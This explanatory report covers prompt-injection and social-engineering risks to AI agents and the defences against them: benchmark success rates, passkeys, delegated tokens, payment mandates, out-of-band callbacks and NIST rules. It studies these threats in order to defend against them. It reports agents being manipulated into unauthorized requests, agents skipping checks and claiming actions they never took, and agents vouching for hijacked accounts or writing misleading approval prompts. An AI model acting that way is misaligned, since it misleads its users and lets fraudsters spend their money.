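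Since then, Anthropic has published success rates by number of attempts. Its September 2026 results use a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks collected from public competitions. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and 1.0% of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others. These are very good results for Claude, but the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model being tested.

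The rates also depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5. In the benchmark's September version, which had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, Opus 5's rate was 4.8%.

### Whether recognition can be good enough

OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says that using one will not always be feasible or affordable. Schneier is more pessimistic and writes that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", though he acknowledges that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader replied that the paper Schneier linked to was about jailbreaks, and that future models might separate trusted text from untrusted text. The objection is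 reasonable, but that separation wouldn't help an agent decide whether the department head really approved a refund.

Resistance has clearly improved, but more capable models are not always more resistant. On the July version of the benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5, a less capable model from the same company. But without filters, 90.9% of attempts by Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 19.5% against Sonnet 5.

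The pessimists' best argument is arithmetic. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of attacks, which is far better than most agents did on SEA. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Making the agent ten times harder to manipulate, so that only 0.1% of attempts succeed, reduces the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds to about 10%. But the attacker can raise that chance back to 63% by making 1,000 attempts. At three cents each, the cost of the AI-written emails in the Braunschweig experiment, the extra 900 would cost $27.

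Real attempts, however, are correlated, which can help the defender a great deal. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, without safeguards. Independent attempts at that rate would reach 86% after ten tries, but the actual rate after 200 was 78.6%. Situations evidently vary widely in how easy they are to exploit. Successes were also concentrated in Anthropic's later computer-use tests of Opus 5, where five of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same one of 14 scenarios. If the successes had fallen at random, the chance of all five landing in one scenario would be about 1 in 38,000.

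People are less consistent. In the San Diego trial, the average phishing email fooled 12.7% of recipients, and 56% of employees clicked at least once in eight emails, compared with about 66% if clicks had been independent. An employee who had ignored several phishing emails could still easily fall for the next one.

Consistency protects an agent from repeated attacks, but it also means that one successful attack can work in many places. Thousands of companies may use the same model, and Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. An attacker who can find a vulnerable agent elsewhere does not need to wear down a well-defended one.

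A lockout helps by limiting the number of attempts. If the system blocks a sender after five failures, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds only about 5% of the time. The attacker can start again under another name, though, as the researcher on Discord did after an agent refused to deal with him.

It is therefore useful for someone to investigate failed attempts. Suppose each failure has a 10% chance of alerting a person who then shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker's overall chance of success, however long he keeps trying, is

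0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 9%

With a 1% chance of an alert, it rises to about 50%. If an agent turns away a fraudster without alerting anyone, he can keep trying until something works.

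## Separating identity, evidence and permission

An attacker gains little by persisting if the people he deceives have nothing useful to give him. Passkeys, which are replacing passwords on many websites, apply this idea to logging in.

### Why a passkey is hard to give away

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that a user's device creates for one website. The private key stays on the device or in a password manager. The website keeps the public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. The login takes two messages between the site S and the device D:

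S → D: N

D → S: sig(N, d)

Here N is a number that the site uses only once, d is the address the browser is actually connected to, and sig is the device's signature on both, made with the private key. The site accepts the login if the signature is valid, N is the number it just sent, and d is its own address.

Suppose a victim opens a fake bank page, which fetches a fresh N from the real bank and passes it to her device. The browser looks for a passkey registered for the fake page's address, finds none, and signs nothing. Even if faulty software did sign, the signature would cover the fake address and the real bank would reject it. Even if the victim is sure she is at her bank, she has no password to type or code to read out.

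The fake advertising portals that drew a second browser window would also fail, because the browser uses the real address, not the drawn one.

Passkeys protect only the login, however. If a website also accepts a password and a texted code, an attacker can ask for those instead. An attacker can also still get in through the help desk. And a customer can log in to her real bank with a passkey and then send her savings to a fraudster.

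### What an agent can do once the user has logged in

An AI agent on a fake login page has the same protection as a person, because the browser won't sign for the wrong address for either of them. But agents often start work after the login. A browser agent may work in a window where the user is already logged in to her email, her bank and a few shops. Each site has given the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with every request so the user doesn't have to log in again for each page. The bank can use the cookie to identify whose session it is, but not to determine whether the user or her agent made a request, or whether the agent did so because of a line in a stranger's email.

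The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that develops passkeys, acknowledged in April that existing login methods assume a person is acting directly, and that users may have to share their credentials with agents. Dashlane, a password manager company, told the group that it was working on ways for agents to use passkeys without exposing sensitive data. That should stop an attacker from tricking an agent into revealing a key, but it would not stop him from tricking the agent into logging in and doing something harmful.

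### The confused deputy

Programs had this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Tymshare let the compiler write to files in a protected directory so that it could record statistics there. Customers could also have the compiler save debugging output to a file they chose. One customer learned the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and entered it as the file for his debugging output. He had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

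Hardy points out that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler extra permission. The obvious repairs don't work well. If the compiler rejected the billing file by name, other sensitive files would still be exposed, and if it rejected the whole directory, people with a legitimate reason to write there would be blocked. Tymshare changed its system so that the compiler could specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. This fixed the compiler's problem, but some applications soon needed more than two kinds of authority.

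Hardy preferred capabilities, which are objects that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would have to supply one for the destination file, and this customer had none for the billing file.

Meta's assistant was in much the same position as the compiler, and so is an agent that reads a stranger's email while logged in as its user. The agent can act on the stranger's request with the authority of the user's login.

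Capabilities are a less complete solution for agents, though. A compiler's programmers decide in advance which authority goes with which file, whereas a language model has to infer this from text that a stranger may have written. An agent that holds a capability for the payroll file may use it because someone persuaded it to by email. A designer can at least limit the agent to the capabilities its current task requires, so that it has little authority to misuse if someone deceives it.

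### Giving an agent part of a user's authority

Delegated tokens are one established way to do this. The user logs in to the service herself, without giving the agent her password, and chooses what the agent may do. The service then issues a token that the agent presents with each request, and software at the service checks whether the token covers the request. A travel assistant might have a token that lets it read the user's calendar for a month but not change it. If an email persuades the assistant to try to delete her meetings, the calendar service will refuse the request.

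Tokens of this kind are often too broad for payments, because permission to spend from an account covers both a train ticket and a transfer to a thief. A signed mandate is a more specific permission, in which the user states what the agent may buy and on what terms. The companies that handle the payment check the purchase against it.

### A purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, and its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and arranges the purchase. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. The merchant sells the goods, and a payment processor collects the money. The user approves the purchase on a trusted surface, a screen that shows her exactly what she is signing and that the agent cannot alter. One company may play several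 roles, but no language model may run the trusted surface.

There are two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the credential provider and the processor what it may pay. Each can be open, which means that it sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, which means that it covers one finished order. (Earlier versions of AP2 used the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".)

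Suppose a user wants running shoes for no more than $120 by Friday, and leaves her agent to find them while she is on a flight:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate with these limits. Both include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and should expire as soon as is practical.
2. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the user, and she signs them.
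3. The agent chooses a pair of shoes. The merchant sends it a signed checkout, a document that fixes the items and the price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. They contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the document.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks the signatures and the limits, and returns a payment credential.
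6. The agent sends the credential and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks that the hash matches the checkout it issued and that the order is within the user's limits.
7. The merchant passes the credential to its processor, which checks that it covers this particular checkout before taking the payment.
8. The agent receives receipts for the checkout and the payment. Together with the mandates, they can serve as evidence if anyone later disputes the purchase.

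If the user is present, she sees the finished checkout on the trusted surface and signs the closed mandates herself, so she doesn't need the open ones.

Now suppose a web page persuades the agent to buy a $900 watch. The agent can sign closed mandates for the watch, but the credential provider's software will not return a credential because the price exceeds the limit. AP2 treats the agent itself as a potential attacker and requires all verification to run in deterministic code, even at a merchant that uses a language model to talk to customers.

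AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. If someone deceives the agent before it drafts the open mandates, the main protection is the user reading the screen. A thief can also exploit loose limits. A fake shop offering nonexistent running shoes for $89 would satisfy every limit in the example.

Reuse is another weakness. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until the previous one has been rejected, because it could otherwise buy the shoes from three shops. But the rule depends on the agent, which the designers distrust, so it is only reliable if someone else tracks the mandates the agent presents.

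### Agent payments in late 2026

EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind the chip card standards, has proposed a way to track an agent's spending against what a consumer has authorized. Its draft framework of 1 September describes "Intent Services", a shared record of the authorization that the companies involved could consult before, during and after a payment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries, whose fourth purchase could exceed the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. The draft was open for comment until the end of September. EMVCo presents it as a foundation for possible specifications and has left a standard way of identifying the agent for possible later work.

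The rules for mandates are also unfinished. Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* describes Verifiable Intent as a tamper-resistant record that links a user's identity, the user's instructions and the agent's action. A working group chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa is using both contributions as the starting point for a standard.

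The card companies have gone ahead without one. Mastercard announced the first agent purchase on its network in October 2025, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Mastercard agentic commerce is here* (2025), and planned to offer its Agent Pay service to all its US card issuers that November. Mastercard's *Earnings review Q2 2026* (2026) mentions live transactions around the world. Visa had recorded hundreds of controlled purchases by December 2025, and its Agentic Ready programme lets banks test agent payments with Visa cards at real merchants. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reported that Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for agents, in November 2026.

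Visa released its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to Visa, each agent has its own cryptographic signature so that merchants can distinguish legitimate agents from malicious bots. This is useful, but a legitimate agent that a fraudster has deceived produces the same valid signature.

Several other groups are working on overlapping rules. *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reported in August that about two dozen companies had joined to standardize authorization for agent payments. According to *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (PYMNTS, 2026), the payments company Ant International was developing a "know your agent" framework with Visa and Mastercard in September. Some of the overlap may have commercial causes, since *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes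 the card networks as competing to control these rules. Agents can make real purchases while the industry is still deciding how to prove that a user permitted them.

### An experiment in which every sender was genuine

Verifying who sent a message does not establish that an agent should do what the sender wants. Boots studied this in October 2026 using 1,260 simulated episodes in which trusted software had confirmed every agent's identity.

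In each episode, a coordinator agent had to prepare a short brief about an event or a resource, with help from agents that did research, verified claims and published the result. An adversarial agent tried to get the coordinator to go beyond its instructions, for example by releasing the brief outside the organisation without the user's approval. All the agents ran on the same small model, Qwen3-4B, but had separate conversations. The coordinator could see the record of what the user had permitted, and a software gateway compared each requested action with that record before carrying it out. Boots counted what the coordinator requested separately from what the gateway allowed.

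The table gives the main comparisons, with 60 pairs of episodes in each of the first three rows and 80 in each of the others.

| What changed | What Boots counted | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adversary appealed to an earlier agreement | Unauthorized requests | 43.3% | 96.7% |
| The adversary claimed authority, and the necessary evidence was missing | Unsupported claims marked as verified | 0% | 0% |
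| The adversary claimed authority, and the user had not approved the action | Unauthorized requests | 100% | 100% |
| The coordinator could see where reports came from | Unauthorized requests | 47.5% | 76.25% |
| The coordinator had help checking evidence and permission, instead of seeing where reports came from | Unauthorized requests | 76.25% | 15% |

The coordinator had agreed to prepare a cited brief and have the evidence reviewed. The adversary then proposed an external release. In one version, it asked the coordinator to consider the proposal on its merits, and in the other, it argued that the earlier agreement supported the release. In both versions, the user's permission was the same and the coordinator got its facts right. In 32 pairs, the appeal to the earlier agreement led to an unauthorized request when the neutral version did not, and the reverse never happened.

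This fits Meincke and colleagues' experiment on drug requests, where commitment had the largest effect of the seven principles. But commitment may explain less of Boots's result than it seems to. When the coordinator had no earlier agreement, it made unauthorized requests in all 60 episodes, so the 43.3% may be the figure that most needs explaining. Perhaps the agreement's promise to check evidence, or the words "on its merits", made the coordinator more careful, and the appeal removed that caution. Boots acknowledges that the appeal may have changed the force of the request in other ways, and that further wordings need testing.

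A low count of unauthorized requests can also be misleading. In another control, the coordinator merely acknowledged an earlier message, and it made unauthorized requests in only four of 60 episodes. But it never asked for the research and verification it needed, and in 38 episodes it marked unsupported claims as verified.

**Claimed authority.** Boots found no effect of claimed authority in two tests, but only one of them could have shown an increase. In one test, the coordinator already made an unauthorized request every time, so a claim of authority could not raise the rate. In the other, the rate was 0% and stayed there, which is weak evidence that a title alone does not make this model accept an unsupported figure. With 60 trials, a true rate of up to about 5% would be hard to rule out.

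Showing the coordinator where each report came from made it considerably more likely to exceed its permission, so better labels may not solve the problem. Boots does not know why this happened. One guess is that the model went ahead because a well-documented report looks more official. A report's origin is useful for judging its claims, but it has no bearing on whether the user has agreed to publish them.

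The best defence told the coordinator to check what the user had allowed and gave it results from trusted software that had compared the claims with the records. Boots did not test the two parts separately. In these tests, the coordinator never marked an unsupported claim as verified, even without the defence, so the instructions about permission may account for most of the defence's effect. With the defence, the coordinator still completed all 80 honest tasks, half of which required it to take an action that the user had approved.

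Even with the checks, however, the coordinator made unauthorized requests in 27.5% of attacks on the event task, compared with 2.5% on the resource task. Such a large difference between two similar tasks suggests that the rate on a third might also be quite different.

Qwen3-4B has only about 4 billion parameters, and Boots switched off its step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might well notice that the record did not permit a release. The adversary was the same small model with a limited choice of messages, so a better attacker might do more damage. The percentages come from one model and two fictional tasks, so they are a poor guide to any agent that a company would deploy today.

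### Checking permission outside the model

The gateway in Boots's experiment blocked every unauthorized request, as expected, because it was a deterministic check and the adversary could not alter the record it relied on. Improving the coordinator's judgement reduced its unauthorized requests to 15%, and the gateway blocked those too.

Boots recommends that a gateway compare the operation, the agent that will carry it out and the details of the request with what the user granted. If the gateway checks only that an agent may pay suppliers, an attacker can still change the account number. Neither a claim of approval in a message nor an earlier agreement with another agent should add to the agent's permissions.

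Boots also recommends keeping a record of blocked requests so that someone can investigate them. A blocked request is a better warning than a suspicious email because the agent has already tried to do something it shouldn't. But an agent that often exceeds its permission by mistake will produce many false alarms, so a gateway works better with a model that makes few such mistakes.

The main practical difficulty is writing the permissions down. A rule that an agent may draft but not publish is easy to enforce, while "deal with my email" gives software almost nothing to check. Some useful limits are simple, though. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments, a distinction software can easily enforce. Users may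 get tired of granting permissions one at a time and approve everything at once, leaving the gateway very little to block.

Even precise permissions do not settle whether a claim is true. Suppose a company lets its agent pay a regular supplier up to $10,000 a month, and an email from the supplier's address gives a new bank account. The address is genuine and the payment is within the limit, but a thief may have broken into the supplier's mailbox. A gateway could refuse any account not already on record, but honest suppliers sometimes change banks, and then someone has to find out whether the new account really belongs to the supplier.

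## Checking a request over a second channel

The usual way to check that a supplier's request really came from them is to telephone them. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends using a second channel to verify any request to change account information. In business email compromise, criminals typically take over a genuine email account and use it to redirect payments. The FBI counted 305,033 incidents worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023, with about $55.5 billion lost or put at risk.

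Out-of-band verification means confirming a request over a channel that the requester did not choose and does not control. A callback is the simplest kind. Suppose an email from a supplier's address asks a company to pay an $8,000 invoice into a new bank account:

1. The clerk puts the payment on hold and doesn't reply to the email.
2. She looks up the supplier's telephone number in the company's own records, in an entry older than the email.
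3. She calls that number and asks for someone who handles the supplier's accounts.
4. She asks which account the company should pay, without reading out the number in the email.
5. She pays only if the answer matches the email. If it doesn't, or if nobody answers, the payment stays on hold.

In the notation used for Meta's reset codes, let R be whoever sent the email, C the clerk, S the supplier at the recorded number, and x the new account:

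R → C: x

C → S: which account?

S → C: y

The clerk pays only if y = x. A thief who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can send x as often as he likes, but he can't make y match unless he also controls the telephone or deceives the person who answers it.

For the callback to work, the contact details must come from the checker's own records, the second channel must not fail along with the first, the confirmation must name the exact action, and silence must count as a refusal.

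### How attackers get control of the second channel

The easiest way for an attacker to defeat a second-channel check is to supply the phone number for it. A fraudulent email might give a "new direct line" for questions about the invoice, and a clerk who calls it to check will reach the thief. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) tells people to verify a caller through official, publicly available contact details, never through those the caller provides. The FBI received nearly 61,000 complaints about these impostors between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion.

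The clerk also has to place the call herself. Scammers can make a genuine number appear on her screen, so an incoming call from the supplier's recorded number is weak evidence that the supplier is calling. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) advises people to hang up, verify the correct number and then call it. The same notice describes criminals who buy search advertisements for fake bank websites, so a number from a hurried web search may also be the attacker's. A number the company stored long before the request is safer.

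An attacker might also plant a false number in the company's records, by phoning in March to "update" the supplier's number and then requesting a change of bank account in April, so that the company's call to check the request reaches the attacker. Changing a contact number therefore needs as strong a check as changing a bank account, ideally a call to the old number. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) similarly advises individuals to confirm an acquaintance's new number over a platform they have already confirmed. The impostors in that campaign asked almost immediately to move the conversation to an encrypted app such as Signal. Victims could mistake the app for a second channel, but it provided no independent check because the impostor had chosen it.

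A SIM swap defeats a callback even when the clerk dials the right number. Two channels can also share a weakness. If the supplier's phone system forwards calls to an app that uses the same password as the supplier's email, a thief with that password controls both channels.

Some criminals fake the second channel themselves. The FBI describes callers who pose as bank staff and pass the victim to a second criminal posing as the police. The victim hears two apparently separate organisations agree, although the first caller introduced the second. Others keep the victim on the phone for the whole fraud, which leaves her no chance to call anyone else.

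Cloned voices make this kind of false confirmation more convincing. A voice message from "the finance director" may seem to confirm an email, but in tests by Barrington and colleagues, listeners usually mistook a clone for the real speaker. A proper callback relies on the number rather than the voice, so a clone alone doesn't defeat it. A clone with a SIM swap might, because the clerk would dial the right number and hear the expected voice.

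A question or a secret word can help verify a caller. According to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*, a Ferrari executive stopped a voice-clone attack by asking the caller a question. The FBI suggests that families agree on a secret word. This works however good the clone is, but anyone who says the word to an impostor has given it away. The FBI still recommends looking for distorted hands and listening for odd word choices, though it concedes that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. Advice on spotting such flaws will probably go out of date much sooner than the advice to call back.

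### Vague answers and no answer

Suppose the clerk reaches the real supplier and asks, "Did you email us about the invoice?" The supplier says yes, because it did send an invoice last week. The clerk then pays the thief, who had sent his own email about the same invoice. The clerk can avoid this by asking the supplier to state the account number.

A true answer about identity can mislead in the same way. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tests how well language models resist social engineering. In one case, a staff directory confirms that a Maya Chen works for the organisation, but another record lists a different team as responsible for the unit in question. In a second case, the contact's identity and role are genuine, but the contact says an application has final approval when it has passed only a preliminary review. In either case, a clerk who called the organisation to ask whether the person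 worked there would truthfully be told "yes".

It is a problem if a procedure treats silence as approval. A clerk might leave the supplier a voicemail saying she will pay at five o'clock unless she hears otherwise, and an attacker who knows that the supplier is closed for a holiday only has to wait.

If silence counts as a refusal, some honest suppliers will get their money late. A second contact on record would make this rarer. Without one, staff will be tempted to make exceptions for suppliers who sound annoyed, and a thief could get an exception by posing as an annoyed supplier.

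### NIST's rules for codes and account recovery

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) turns several of these conditions into requirements for logging in and recovering accounts. NIST wrote the guidelines for US federal agencies, though other organisations also use them.

In NIST's version of out-of-band authentication, the service uses a code to link a login to a device the user has already registered. The user copies the code from the device to the login page, or the reverse. The attempt becomes invalid after ten minutes, so not responding counts as a refusal. Each code works only once, and the service must limit failed attempts. Requesting a new code does not reset the count of failures.

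NIST no longer accepts a third method, in which the user compares a code on her phone with one on the login page and approves the login if they match. Users could press "approve" without comparing the codes, and some did so to end a stream of prompts. Copying a code shows that the user is taking part in the login, much as a supplier's answer to a request for the account number shows that the supplier has looked it up.

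NIST bars email as the second channel for logging in, partly because an attacker may need only a password to read it. It allows text messages and voice calls over the telephone network, with restrictions. Services that use them must offer users an alternative and should consider warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before sending a code.

Changing the registered phone number counts as adding a new way to log in. NIST requires the user to authenticate first, generally at the strongest level the account supports, and requires the service to notify the user afterward through a separate channel. Under these rules, an attacker could not just call the service, give a new number and wait for the code.

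NIST states that out-of-band authentication is not resistant to phishing. A code, like a passkey, protects only the login and does not show that the account's owner wants to pay a particular supplier.

Account recovery is harder because the user has lost her normal proof of identity. For an account protected by two factors, NIST generally requires one of the following:

- two recovery codes obtained by different methods
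- one recovery code and one login method that still works
- a repeat of the original identity check, if the service carried one out

A user can print or write down a recovery code in advance, receive one at an address she has already verified, or have the service send one to a trusted person she has named. A code is valid for up to 10 minutes if sent by text or voice call, for up to 24 hours if sent by email, and for up to 21 days if posted within the contiguous United States. An emailed code alone is not enough to recover an account that uses two-factor authentication.

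These rules offer a way to handle the caller who claimed to be Dana Reyes and said she had lost her phone. The real Dana could read out a code she had printed at home and get a second one from her sister. An impostor who knew her employee number and her manager's name would have neither code. But he might call the sister and ask for hers, so the sister needs to know when to refuse.

NIST also lets a service offer its own recovery method, such as a conversation with a support agent, if the service documents a risk analysis. But the recovery options for accounts with two factors do not include such a method, so it is rather unclear how it fits into the rules.

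After any recovery, the service must notify the user. It must also let her register at least two addresses for these notices, so an attacker who controls one mailbox may not be able to hide the message. Like the confirmation emails in Clorox's procedure, the notice arrives too late to prevent the takeover.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 30% of false requests fool a company's payments desk, and that a callback fails to catch 5% of the requests that do. The share that gets through is

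0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5%

Now suppose the attacker controls the recorded number in 20% of cases. The callback always fails in those cases and still fails 5% of the time in the others:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24%

The share that gets through rises to 0.30 × 0.24 = 7.2%, nearly five times as high. All these numbers are invented. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the company improves one part of the check.

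| Invented case | Callback fails | False requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No callback | – | 30% |
| Attacker never controls the number | 5% | 1.5% |
| Attacker controls the number in 20% of cases | 24% | 7.2% |
| As above, but with half as many ordinary failures | 22% | 6.6% |
| As above, but the attacker controls the number half as often | 14.5% | 4.4% |

Once attackers can take over the number, training clerks to ask better questions helps only a little, much less than protecting the number or choosing a channel that is harder to take over.

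The calculation assumes that requests that fool the desk are no more likely than others to come from an attacker who controls the number. In practice, an attacker prepared enough to fool the desk may also have taken control of the number, so the true share could be higher than 7.2%.

### An AI receptionist that visitors can confuse

A second channel is useful only if nobody can get through without it. *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, the formal analysis by Quamara and Viganò, examines this problem in an AI receptionist planned for the Rome headquarters of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company. The receptionist is a kiosk with an animated avatar and a chatbot built on a language model. A visit should go like this:

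1. An employee books the visit, and the guest receives a booking QR code by email.
2. The guest scans the code at the kiosk.
3. The kiosk emails the guest a verification link.
4. The guest clicks the link, which sends the meeting details back to the kiosk.
5. The kiosk tells the employee that the guest has arrived and asks for consent to let the guest in.
6. The guest receives an access QR code for the turnstiles.

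Quamara and Viganò modelled only the exchange between the guest and the kiosk. They assumed secure channels and no attacker, so every failure starts with an honest guest's mistake. Their tool, X-Men, produced 12 altered versions of the procedure in which the guest skips a step, adds one, uses the wrong code or link, or does things out of order. It also adjusted the kiosk's behaviour to fit the mistake. The Tamarin program then searched each version for violations of three security goals, and their results table shows that all three failed:

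| Security goal | Versions in which it failed |
|---|---|
| A guest can get an access code only through the verification link | 8 of 12 |
| The access code corresponds to a valid booking | 3 of 12 |
| A guest cannot use two different booking codes to enter | 1 of 12 |

In the reordered version, the guest receives the link but scans the booking code again instead of clicking. The kiosk accepts the second scan as a valid step and sends another link to authenticate the guest, which breaks the first goal. A guest who clicks a link from a different booking can break the first two goals. A guest who scans two booking codes can start two sessions at once, which breaks the third goal.

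The results for skipped steps are less clear. The table shows the first goal failing in five of the eight versions with skipped steps, including one in which the guest never clicks the link. If that is right, a guest could get an access code without the second check. But according to the accompanying discussion, a skipped step leaves the procedure unfinished, so no goal is violated. The table and the discussion are also inconsistent about a guest who shows the wrong booking code. Each goal still fails at least once when the disputed results are left out.

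The real kiosk may reject mistakes that the model's kiosk tolerates, so these failures do not prove that the real one is vulnerable. Quamara and Viganò suggest using each failure as a test case for the finished system. They also suggest comparing the arrival time with the booking time, which would catch some wrong codes. A stricter design would issue an access code only after the kiosk had received a click on the link for that particular booking.

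Doing the two checks in the correct order would still not make them independent. The booking code and the verification link both go to the guest's email, so a thief who can read that mailbox can pass both. The employee's consent, which the model leaves out, is probably a better second check, especially if the employee sees the guest on a video call and knows what the guest looks like.

### Letting software make the callback

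An AI agent told to verify requests may skip the check. In fraud simulations by He and colleagues, agents skipped most checks, sometimes claimed actions they had not taken, and sometimes believed accomplices. A second agent may not provide an independent check. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents asked a possibly hijacked account to vouch for itself and reinforced each other's confidence.

Skipped checks quickly cancel the benefit of a good callback. In the invented example, suppose the callback fails only 5% of the time but the agent makes it in only 15% of cases. The share of false requests that get through is

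0.30 × (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.05) ≈ 25.7%

This is hardly better than the 30% without any callback.

Ordinary software should therefore start the check and read the result. When an agent asks to pay an account that is not on record, the payment system can hold the money, look up the supplier's contact details and ask the supplier about that payment. The supplier can enter the account number on a keypad or in a form, and the software compares it with the requested one. If no answer arrives in time, the software refuses the payment. The agent can report the outcome to its user but can't change it or fake a confirmation.

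The agent must also be unable to edit the contact details on its own, or an attacker could persuade it to change the supplier's number first. The rule should apply to every new account, not just to requests the agent finds suspicious, because a good pretext won't seem suspicious.

An agent can do parts of this procedure more reliably than a tired employee. A clerk may skip a callback because the last twenty confirmed honest requests, especially late in the day, or because they worry about offending someone. An agent can call back every time, compare every digit and wait until Monday if necessary. It has no advantage over the clerk if a thief has taken over the recorded number.

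Automatic checking also takes up other people's time. A supplier that gets a call about every invoice will soon stop listening carefully, so it makes sense to call only when the account changes. If the supplier uses an AI agent to answer the telephone, a "yes" may reflect only the model's tendency to be agreeable. The supplier's software should take the answer from its accounting records instead.

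A company's automated call asking a supplier to confirm its bank details sounds a lot like a scam. A supplier that follows the FBI's advice will hang up, find the company's number in its own records and call back. The company should make sure that whoever answers can find the payment and complete the check.

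## Asking a person to approve what an agent does

A company can also require approval from the agent's own user. Many AI agents wait for the user to press "Approve" before they send a file, run a command or pay a bill. The user knows what she asked for, and an attacker who has deceived the agent usually hasn't deceived her too, so her approval looks like a strong check.

But she approves a description of the action, and in many products the agent writes that description. If a thief has convinced the agent that a new bank account belongs to a regular supplier, the agent will probably ask her to approve a payment to the supplier. Researchers have also shown that an attacker who controls an agent can make its descriptions misleading. The Instagram reset codes had a similar flaw, because the person asking for the reset chose where the code would go.

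### When a message can get past an untrusted computer

Banks and election officials faced this problem before AI agents existed, because malicious software on a customer's or voter's computer can change what appears on the screen. Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, worked out exactly when secure communication is still possible. Their model has four parties:

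- The human, H, is honest. She can read, write, compare and remember messages and make up random values, but she can't do cryptography without help.
- The computer, P, is under the attacker's complete control.
- The device, D, is out of the attacker's reach. It might be a card reader with its own small screen, or just a printed sheet of codes.
- The server, S, is honest. It might belong to a bank.

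The human has no direct link to the server. An attacker can read, change or invent anything that travels to or from the computer, while the other links are secure.

A message is authentic if the server accepts it as the human's only when she really did communicate it. For messages of her own choosing, such as a payment of any amount to any account, a protocol that guarantees this exists if and only if:

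1. there is a path from the human to the server, which may run through the computer
2. there is a link between the human and the device, in at least one direction
3. there is at least one link into the device and at least one link out of it.

Without a link from the human to the device, the device cannot receive the message she wants to send. She can then send only plain text, which the computer can replace with other plain text. A printed sheet of codes therefore works only for choices printed on it in advance, such as the candidates in an election.

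A user does not have to type her message into the device, because reading what it displays can be enough. Keeping a message secret is harder, because she must be able to type it into the device and there must be a path from the device to the server.

Secrets shared in advance are an exception. Suppose a customer and her bank agree on two secrets, x and y, at a branch. Later she sends x through the computer, and the bank understands that she means y. She needs no device, because the computer has neither secret beforehand and so cannot substitute another valid message. But x works only once, and the method covers only messages that the two have already agreed on, so she could not use it to pay a plumber she found this morning. Basin and colleagues consider such protocols of little practical interest, because people would normally read the secrets off a sheet, which counts as a device.

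Basin and colleagues proved the theorem for compromised computers, and extending it to AI agents is an inference. It seems reasonable as a worst case, because an agent under an attacker's influence could change, invent or withhold messages much as malicious software could. If the inference is right, no approval window that the agent can alter will be secure for requests of the user's own choosing, however well it is worded. The user would then need a trusted display, a screen whose contents the agent cannot change. This could be a separate device, or a window that the operating system protects from the agent, like the trusted surface on which users sign payment mandates.

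### A payment through an untrusted computer

Basin and colleagues give a protocol for a device that can only display things to its owner. Suppose a customer wants to pay a plumber $400. Let m be the message "pay $400 to account 7731", and let k be a secret key that the device shares with the bank. The device can compute an authentication code c = h(k, m), which nobody can compute without the key. The payment goes like this:

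H → P: m

P → D: m

D → H: m, c

H → P: c

P → S: m, c

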